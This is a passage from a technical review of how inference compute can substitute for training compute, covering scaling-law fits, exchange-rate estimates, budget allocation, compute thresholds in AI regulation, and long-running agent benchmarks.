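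|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 37 million | 27 | 1.40% | 901 million | 1.1 | 0.30% |
| ARC-Easy | 149 million | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

The budget allows a 37-million-parameter model 27 answers per question and a 901-million-parameter model about one. The comparison is fair in generation FLOP, but only the smaller model can benefit much from repeated sampling with a perfect verifier.

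On the hardest tasks, each answer from the larger models still appears more likely to be correct. When success is unlikely on every question, coverage is about the average success rate times k, the number of answers per question. On OpenBookQA, the small model gives 24 times as many answers but has less than five times the coverage, so each of its answers is about a fifth as likely to be correct. On ARC-Easy, it gives four times as many answers and has twice the coverage, so each is about half as likely to be correct.

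The very low scores on the science questions come from the grading. OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tests, and guessing among four options would give 25%, but the team calculated coverage from the probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer.

The baseline may also be weaker than it could be. On five of the eight tasks, the Chinchilla-optimal model was the largest in the collection, with 901 million parameters. At this training budget, it was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, while the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of about 460 million parameters, which could generate two answers with the inference compute the larger model uses for one.

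Roberts and colleagues also extended their forecasts to training budgets of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, 400,000 times the largest in their experiments. For these forecasts they set inference compute at 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, enough for one answer from the original 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. At the largest training budget, the rule of 20 gives a model of 289 billion parameters, and the inference budget covers only about a quarter of an answer from it. The formulas accept fractional values of k, but a real user couldn't run that model within the budget. Part of the predicted shift towards small models at this scale therefore comes from the choice of inference budget.

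### After fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on three of the tasks and repeated the comparison. They fine-tuned the models once to predict both the questions and the answers, and once to predict only the answers.

| Task and fine-tuning method | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
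| OpenBookQA, questions and answers | 2.8% | 0.45% |
| OpenBookQA, answers only | 2.6% | 0.38% |
| SciQ, questions and answers | 56.1% | 29.0% |
| SciQ, answers only | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy, questions and answers | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| ARC-Easy, answers only | 8.2% | 3.4% |

The overtrained models kept their lead, but the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. Roberts and colleagues connect this drop to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The relative advantage was smallest on SciQ with answers only, where both models scored highest. There, an 84-million-parameter model with 12 answers scored 9 points higher than a 347-million-parameter model with about three.

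### Additive terms and interactions

Approach 1 and Apple's formula make different predictions about how far sampling can replace training. In Approach 1, going from one answer to ten lowers L by the same amount for every model, because G/k^γ does not contain N or D. In Apple's formula, the effect of each additional answer depends on the model's training.

The additive form also limits how far extra sampling can make up for less training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L = 1 when the model gives one answer, with 0.6 coming from the training terms and 0.4 from the sampling term. Suppose also that the exponents are 0.2 for training compute and 0.3 for the number of answers, k. Cutting training compute tenfold raises the training part to 0.95, and the model then needs about 1,100 answers to reduce the sampling part to 0.05 and bring L back to 1. After a twentyfold cut, the training part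 alone is 1.09, so L stays above 1 however many answers the model gives. Under Apple's formula, enough answers can make up for any deficit as long as the slope in k remains negative.

Both forms can fit real data because each is a good approximation for part of the range. When all k answers to a question are likely to fail, pass@k is about kp, so −log(pass@k) is about −log p − log k. Training changes the first term and sampling changes the second, so their effects add. Once a question is nearly certain to be solved, neither more training nor more answers can raise pass@k much, and the effects interact. The average in Approach 1 gives most weight to questions that are still hard, where adding the terms is most accurate. Apple's formula describes overall coverage, which also reflects how many questions the model has already solved.

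*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) models this at the level of individual questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success on one attempt is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

The paper uses this model to describe the effects of pretraining and repeated sampling as two separate laws, but together the laws suggest how the two effects could interact. On hard questions, p is about exp(d(θ − z)), so raising θ by 1 has the same effect as multiplying k by e^d. Better training therefore shifts the hard part of the coverage curve sideways if d is the same for every question. If d varies, it helps some questions more than others and can also change the curve's shape.

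### How far the formulas reach

The largest model in any of these fits has 17.6 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP to train. Apple validated its formula containing k on short programming problems, Schaeffer and colleagues used two mathematics benchmarks, and most of the tasks in Train-to-Test scaling need only a word or a short phrase as an answer. Apple's joint formula uses total training compute without separating parameters from data, so it can't be used to compare an overtrained model with one whose compute was divided well between the two. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and data (D), with an average held-out error of 1.8 points, but it applies only to a single answer.

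Coverage also favors models that rely on many attempts. Under Iyengar's bound, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers can lower selected accuracy by up to 27 points for a system with 27 answers, but by at most 1 point for a system with one answer. Checking answers also takes compute. If a 901-million-parameter verifier read all 27 answers from the 37-million-parameter model, inference compute would rise about 25-fold. Most of the tasks Roberts and colleagues used have no check that takes less compute, such as unit tests.

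None of the formulas includes the length of an answer. Setting k = C_inf/(2N) assumes that large and small models write the same number of tokens, which may be reasonable for one-word answers but is doubtful for reasoning. In the Olmo-3 family, for example, the smaller models tended to write more. A small model that needs twice as many tokens per answer can generate only half as many answers on the same inference budget. The fits also include no models trained with reinforcement learning, so they have no term for RL compute and can't predict how much a reasoning model would gain from a longer chain of thought.

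## How much inference replaces training at equal accuracy

The exchange rate between training and inference compute can be written as 10^r, the factor by which inference compute must grow to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. An r of 1 means ten times the inference compute, and an r of 2 means a hundred times. Most estimates of r lie between about 0.6 and 2, but they come from very different kinds of evidence, and the most tightly controlled one comes from a board game.

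### Training against search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, in which a network evaluates positions and suggests moves, a tree search uses this output to look ahead, and the network learns from games it plays against itself using the search.

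The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played 1,024 games against one another, and each received an Elo rating based on the results. Elo ratings are also used in chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Each search covered 64 positions in training. In testing, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and found the least training and search compute that reached each rating on a 9 × 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search compute, so the exchange rate is about 15 and r is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18. This relationship held until the search covered only one position.

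The rate compares multiples of training and inference compute, but the absolute amounts are very different. Jones capped training on the 9 × 9 board at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a network capable of perfect play needs about 500,000 FLOP per position. Cutting training to 10¹⁶ FLOP saves 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while raising the search from 32 positions to 480 adds about 2.2 × 10⁸ FLOP per move. The program would have to play about 400 million moves before the extra search used as much compute as the reduced training saved. Jones attributes this to search having to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

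*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar training curves for Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search. Board games also suit search unusually well, since a program can simulate every move exactly and determine the winner with certainty.

### Techniques for language models and the L-shaped curve

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. For each technique, they estimated the largest range over which one could replace the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table. The spans below are in powers of ten, so 3 means a factor of 1,000. The last column is the inference span divided by the training span, which is the average r over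 the whole range.

| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" gives the rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute, in return for adding somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. No single exchange rate can satisfy this rule in both directions. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1.2 more of inference, then at the same rate, adding one order of magnitude of training compute saves 1.2 of inference, so the saving is larger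 than the addition. The rule makes sense if the curve of equal accuracy bends, so that moving further from the usual balance in either direction requires adding more of one kind of compute for each order of magnitude saved of the other.

Villalobos and Atkinson drew the curves of equal accuracy as an L. At one end, the model has so little training that more inference no longer makes up for further cuts. At the other, inference is already so low that even a large amount of extra training barely reduces it. Repeated sampling, for example, requires at least one answer per question, and more samples stop helping once the model almost never solves the remaining questions. With tree search, the range over which training and inference can be traded also shrinks suddenly to zero as the model approaches perfect play. Developers can often extend the range by combining techniques.

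*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) quantifies the tradeoff as 10 to 100 times the inference compute for 10 times the training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) equates 10 times the inference compute with 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, which is the same range stated in reverse.

Other work measures how much more training would match a technique's accuracy gain, but doesn't give an exchange rate. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up documents from pretraining data while answering. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this improved accuracy as much as 3.56 times the pretraining compute would have, and all the paper's methods together matched at least 11 times the compute. Calculating r also requires the increase in inference compute. If matching 11 times the training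 compute took 20 times the inference compute, r would be log 20 / log 11, or 1.25.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified theoretical model in which a reward function picks one of k candidate answers. In this model, drawing more candidates helps more than adding training data if the reward function is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

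### A rate from released models

Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much inference compute replaces training compute in released models, using test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the test runs into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands of total output tokens. The score for each combination of bands is the average of its ten best runs.

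On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% accuracy with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens.

The value of r also depends on how tokens convert to FLOP. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the less trained models would be smaller and need about 3.2 times less compute per token. The factor of 14.4 in tokens would then be only 4.6 in FLOP, and r would be 0.66. If the two groups of models were equally large and differed only in training data, r would remain 1.16. Counting the compute for attention would raise both values of r, because the less trained models write much longer answers.

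The width of the bands adds more uncertainty. Two models in bands that start one step apart may differ in training compute by half a step to one and a half steps. Dividing 1.16 by those limits gives an r between 0.8 and 2.3. Errors in the training estimates would widen this range, and Ruiloba Portilla says they are large enough to affect the result.

The more serious problem is that the two groups contain different models, released at different times, and later models score higher with the same number of tokens. If the group with less training is newer, better methods have made up for part of its missing compute, and the estimated exchange rate is too low. If that group is older, the rate is too high. There are too few data points to also group the models by release date.

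Post-training causes the same difficulty. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a model without reasoning training needs about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on tests such as GPQA, which is as large as the difference between the two bands. A small model may also have learned from answers written by a much larger one, whose training compute is not counted in the small model's total.

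The apparent plateaus, where average scores level off or fall in the highest token bands, have a similar weakness because the runs in those bands come from the models that write the most. A single model given a larger budget might have kept improving.

### Two models from one developer

Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b removes much of this confounding. OpenAI released both models on the same day with the same effort settings. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the larger, about nine times as much. Token counts are also a better guide to inference compute here, because the larger model uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token.

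For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla plotted each model's score against the logarithm of its output tokens and drew a line from the low-effort score to the high-effort score. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, the larger model's line was 5.15 times as steep as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model's line was steeper. The larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks.

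These slopes affect the exchange rate. Let α be the number of points gained from ten times the training compute, and β the number the less trained model gains from ten times the tokens. Cutting training tenfold loses α points, and recovering them takes 10^r times as many tokens, where r = α/β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 12. If β were 10, r would be 1.2, and the less trained model would need 16 times as many tokens. If β were 5.15 times lower, r would be 6.2, and the model would need 1.5 million times as many, so in practice inference could not replace the missing training. This fits the finding by Snell and colleagues that a small model with extra inference does worst on the hardest problems.

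*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) shows in general terms that a difference in slopes can also depend on the scale used for the score. For example, if more thinking takes a small model from 10% to 30% and a large one from 60% to 85%, the large model gains more points, but the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 3.8 for both. The exchange rate does not depend on the scale in this way, because two systems with equal accuracy also have equal odds.

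Each line in the comparison of the two gpt-oss models has only two points, so it cannot show a plateau. Two models are also too few to show how the slopes change with training compute in general.

### Dividing a budget between training and inference

The exchange rate determines how a developer should divide a budget. Let T be the amount spent on training and I the amount spent on inference over the model's whole lifetime, for all users together. If the developer cuts training by a factor of 10^t, inference must rise by a factor of 10^(rt) to keep the same quality. The total is then

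cost(t) = T · 10^(−t) + I · 10^(rt)

If T and I are already the best choice, changing t slightly in either direction must not lower the total, so the derivative at t = 0 must be zero:

ln 10 · (−T + rI) = 0, which gives T = rI

Total cost is therefore lowest when training spending is r times lifetime inference spending, which makes training's share of the budget r/(1 + r). The table applies this to the estimates above.

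| Estimate | r | Training's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models trained on more data | 0.6 | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond, corrected for model size | 0.66 | 40% |
| Tree search or pruning | 1.0 | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond, tokens only | 1.16 | 54% |
| Hex | 1.18 | 54% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 2.0 | 67% |

Although the estimates of r differ more than threefold, under all of them training and inference each get at most about two thirds of the budget. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used this argument to explain why AI companies spend similar amounts on the two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.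 Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens with a model of the same size.

In Erdil's example, a company starts far from this balance, with 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If r is 1, it can raise training to 10 units and cut inference to 10 without changing the quality of its service, which reduces its total from 101 units to 20. r would have to be at least 10 or at most 0.1 for the best split to be as uneven as ten to one.

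The best balance between training and inference compute also depends on how many questions the model will answer. With r = 1, a company that expects ten times as many questions should use √10, or about 3.2, times as much training compute and 3.2 times less inference compute per question. Total inference compute still rises by a factor of 3.2, so it stays equal to training compute. A company with many users may therefore prefer more training, while someone with a few very valuable questions may do better to run an existing model for a long time.

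The argument assumes that the company can still reduce inference compute by training more. If it has already cut inference as far as its techniques allow, inference may dominate its spending and more training won't help. Erdil thinks this is the most likely way for the prediction to fail. The calculation also assumes that the company can predict demand, and ignores the fall in chip prices between training and later use.

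### Training smaller models for heavy use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out one such exchange in detail. They fixed the quality of a model, as measured by its loss, and searched for the number of parameters N and training tokens D_tr that minimise total compute:

6N·D_tr + 2N·D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, including users' prompts. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla formula and expects D_inf to be 2 trillion. The breakdown below uses the original constants fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues.

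| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.56 trillion | 1.21 trillion |
| Training compute, 10²² FLOP | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Inference compute, 10²² FLOP | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total, 10²² FLOP | 9.6 | 7.9 |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train but 46% less to run, which saves about 17% overall. It is very close to the best size for this level of demand. Its training compute is 1.8 times its inference compute, so by the rule above r should be 1.8 here, and a direct calculation from the loss formula gives the same value. At the Chinchilla-optimal size, r is infinite, because training compute is at its minimum there and a slight reduction in size adds almost nothing to it. As the model gets smaller, r falls, and each further saving in inference takes more training.

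In the loss formula, more training data can make up for a smaller model only down to a certain size, below which no amount of data reaches the target. With the original constants, that minimum size is about 10% of the Chinchilla-optimal size, whereas Harm de Vries had suggested about 30%.

To see whether such long training works in practice, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for larger ones, which was the most they tried at those sizes. However, it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter predict. Calculations like the one above may therefore overstate the saving, because the small model would need more data to match the large one.

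The saving in money can be much larger than the saving in FLOP. Chips may use only about 1% of their capacity when generating text one token at a time, compared with about 50% in training. For a model with the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and 2 trillion tokens of demand, Sardana and colleagues found that the Chinchilla-optimal design used 1.3% more FLOP than the design that needed the least FLOP, but cost 36% more than the cheapest design. The rule T = rI also holds in dollars, with the same r, as long as training and inference each have a fixed price per FLOP. If an inference FLOP costs 50 times as much as a training FLOP and r is 1, the cheapest plan spends the same amount on each but uses 50 times as many FLOP for training as for inference.

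Developers have moved toward smaller models. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size has fallen by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum, counting only active parameters for mixtures of experts. For inference, Sardana and colleagues considered only the compute needed to process a given number of tokens. In their Train-to-Test method, Roberts and colleagues also optimize the number of answers per question.

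### When an exchange rate justifies a decision

Emadi's review of studies up to September 2026 examines what a developer can conclude from results like these. It identifies three common gaps between an experiment and a real decision. The experiment may count a question as solved before the system has chosen an answer, use information that a deployed system won't have, or leave out some of the costs.

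Villalobos and Atkinson's largest span, six steps of inference for three of training, depends on a reliable check that takes little compute. When checking takes a lot of compute, the span in their table is only 1.45 steps of inference for one of training. An invented example from Emadi shows how much the method of selecting an answer matters. Each candidate uses 1 unit of a 12-unit budget and is correct 20% of the time. A selector that uses 0.1 units per candidate picks a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one, and a selector that uses 0.8 units does so 95% of the time. With the first selector, the budget covers ten candidates and the system returns a correct answer 58% of the time. With the second, it covers only six, but the system is right 70% of the time.

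Of the estimates in this section, Jones's comes closest to avoiding all three gaps, because a program playing Hex has to commit to each move and gets no outside help. But the estimate is for a board game rather than language models. Emadi describes the work by Sardana and colleagues as direct evidence about how to divide a budget, provided their loss formula and their assumptions about cost and demand hold. The evidence from Roberts and colleagues supports overtraining when the goal is coverage, but it does not include the compute needed to find the correct answer. Emadi does not combine the studies into one exchange rate because their tasks, models and methods of counting costs differ too much.

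A developer can choose between two systems that both meet the required quality by finding the number of queries at which their total costs are equal, without knowing a general rate. In another of Emadi's examples, one system costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per query, while the other costs 1,600 and 0.09. Their total costs are equal at 3,400/0.05 = 68,000 queries. The second system is cheaper below that number, and the first is cheaper above it.

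### Training-compute thresholds in regulation

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). If inference compute can replace training compute, a model below a threshold could become as capable as one above it.

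Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Four orders of magnitude of inference compute therefore replace three of training compute, so r is 1.33, well within the range of the estimates. It is less certain that the exchange continues for three orders of magnitude of training compute. In Villalobos and Atkinson's table, only repeated sampling with checking that takes little compute replaced that much training compute, and it needed a million times the inference compute. Ord notes that a user might apply such an increase to only a few important tasks, so the total cost could still be affordable.

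Ruiloba Portilla replies that scores level off as token use rises, and that models with more training score higher at every token budget. On this view, limiting training compute still limits what a model can do. However, the evidence for the plateaus comes from comparing different released models and does not cover repeated sampling with a filter, which Ruiloba Portilla leaves to future work. Scores also generally peak at higher token counts in newer models.

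Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree less than this exchange suggests. Ord also expects the most capable models to be those with the most training, since they benefit from inference too, and does not recommend abandoning thresholds. That relationship between training and capability is enough for a threshold that only has to pick out the leading models for closer examination, but not for one meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For such a ban, even one or two steps' worth of extra capability from inference matters, and Ruiloba Portilla accepts that regulators should allow for it when they set the threshold.

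The exchange rate r shows roughly how large that allowance should be. To cover every model that could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model by using up to 100 times as much inference compute, regulators would have to lower the threshold by 2/r orders of magnitude, to 10²⁴ FLOP if r is 1 and to 10²⁵ FLOP if r is 2. Ord suggests a second threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to use large amounts of inference.

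Lower thresholds cover more developers, which is already disputed in the United States. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He argued that the rules would burden smaller companies, since the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

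Developers can also use inference during training. They give a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so it played at a professional level even without search. Ord notes that compute for generating such training data counts towards the European threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the market. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling inference costs make this cycle more affordable, but has no direct evidence that companies use it for language models.

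Regulators could avoid converting inference compute into training compute by testing what models can do with a large inference budget. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) favours keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding controls on inference, such as monitoring by the companies that run the models. The European code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. According to Ord, the AI Act would also let regulators classify a model by its capabilities, but California's law would not.

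## Agents with large token budgets

An agent spends its tokens over many steps, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, follows a GPT-5.5 agent through a 12-hour attempt to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. The agent submitted 224 versions and got a score for each. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, though only 27 of the versions raised it by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came after the agent saw from its partial scores that the estimated motion of the source was the weakest component and spent an hour working on it.

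### How the tokens add up

Before each step, the model rereads the record of all its earlier steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 200,000 tokens at the hundredth step and about 10 million over all hundred. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) estimates that 50 steps on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps about 16 million, so five times as many steps use about 34 times as many tokens. Compute grows more slowly than the token count because servers can store and reuse most of the calculations for text the model has already read.

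When the record nears the limit of the context window, the software can have the model summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and it loses detail. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it could keep notes in files with either window.

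### Budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues' study comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They ran three generations each of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus on five benchmarks. The models had tools on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but not on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) or HealthBench (medical conversations).

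The team added earlier AISI results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models. The first set has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

In the main experiment, every model used the same simple agent software and a high effort setting. Compaction began when the record passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.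 A separate model stopped a run early if it classified at least three successive submissions as the same answer.

The results take the form of a cumulative success curve. Let sᵢ be the best score in run i, and κᵢ the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the run had reached its best score by then and 0 if it had not. If three of five runs succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, the curve steps up to 20%, 40% and 60% at those points.

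Such a curve can never fall, so it can't show harm from longer work. It also counts any correct submission, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one, so it is closer to coverage than to selected accuracy. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

METR also points out that stopping the count partway through a long run gives the same result as a separate run with a smaller budget only if the agent would have worked the same way with that budget. An agent that knows its budget might plan differently, as a person does when given a day for a job instead of a week.

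### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those evaluators commonly use. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of the range as the starting point. The last column converts each gain to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
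| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on FrontierMath is 1.4 problems out of 12, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. Accuracy on TerminalBench rose little in total because the token budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, it rose almost as much as accuracy on FrontierMath.

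AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The table leaves out most of that gain because it starts at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, which is why its results seem to contradict the post.

The 25% also seems to be a relative increase. The post gives an increase of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where McFadyen and colleagues measured gains of at most 12 points. On FrontierMath, a 12-point rise to the final 62.5% is a relative increase of 23%. If the 25% is relative too, agents gained about 13 points on the two software benchmarks to reach roughly 66%.

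HealthBench scores levelled off for a different reason. Without feedback, every run stopped because the agent kept repeating its answer, which left most of the 10 million tokens unused. The curve is flat because the agents ran out of new answers under this procedure, so it doesn't show what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the runs without feedback used the entire budget.

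TerminalBench scores were still rising at the token limit for all six models, and capture-the-flag scores were still rising for all ten. However, the team's test for this is lenient, since it requires a gain of only 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each model made 430 TerminalBench runs in each condition, so two more successes during the last doubling are enough to pass.

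The evidence is stronger for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Agents solved about another 8% of the tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

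Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If runs that cost $1, $4 and $10 succeed 5%, 30% and 40% of the time, the cost per success is $20, about $13 and $25. The $4 budget is the most economical, but accuracy measured at that budget understates what the agent can do, since it succeeds more often with $10.

### Resubmission and feedback

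Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents made 90% of this gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The agents had no tools on that benchmark, so feedback was their only outside evidence about an answer. Feedback had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points with feedback, 13 without) and no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

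This kind of feedback is realistic when a program has a complete set of tests, but someone who asks an expert-level question usually has no one to check the answer. The 9-point figure is more relevant for such questions, and even that applies only if the user can pick out the correct submission.

### One long run or several short ones

A long run lets an agent build on partial results and correct its mistakes, while several shorter runs give it fresh starts, which help when an early decision leads to a dead end. But each run must be long enough to finish the task. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens, a budget of 10 million allows up to five complete attempts, while ten attempts of 1 million tokens would all fail.

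McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to estimate the trade-off between one run with the full budget and ten runs with a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. For HealthBench, they counted a run as a success if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
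| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

The two approaches had the same token limit but didn't necessarily use the same amount of compute. If a single run stops early because the agent repeats itself, the rest of its budget goes unused, while ten short runs can use up to ten times as many tokens. This favours the short runs, especially on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The newest models benefited least from starting over. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

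Agents scored higher with one long run than with several short ones in *EdgeBench*, which gives them partial scores and detailed feedback. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points with one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The agent lost its files, results and feedback history at each restart, so the 6.9-point difference measures the value of keeping them.

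In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the blogger joelbkr reports that the score from a single attempt typically levels off even on a logarithmic time axis, and that a larger number of shorter attempts can match it. The *EdgeBench* result suggests that this depends on how much an agent can learn from its earlier work. Agents can also work together, and Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* notes that a group can use more tokens than one agent could handle in a single context. Part of the group's advantage comes from this larger budget. Anthropic's research system, for example, used 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one.

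### A curve for long runs

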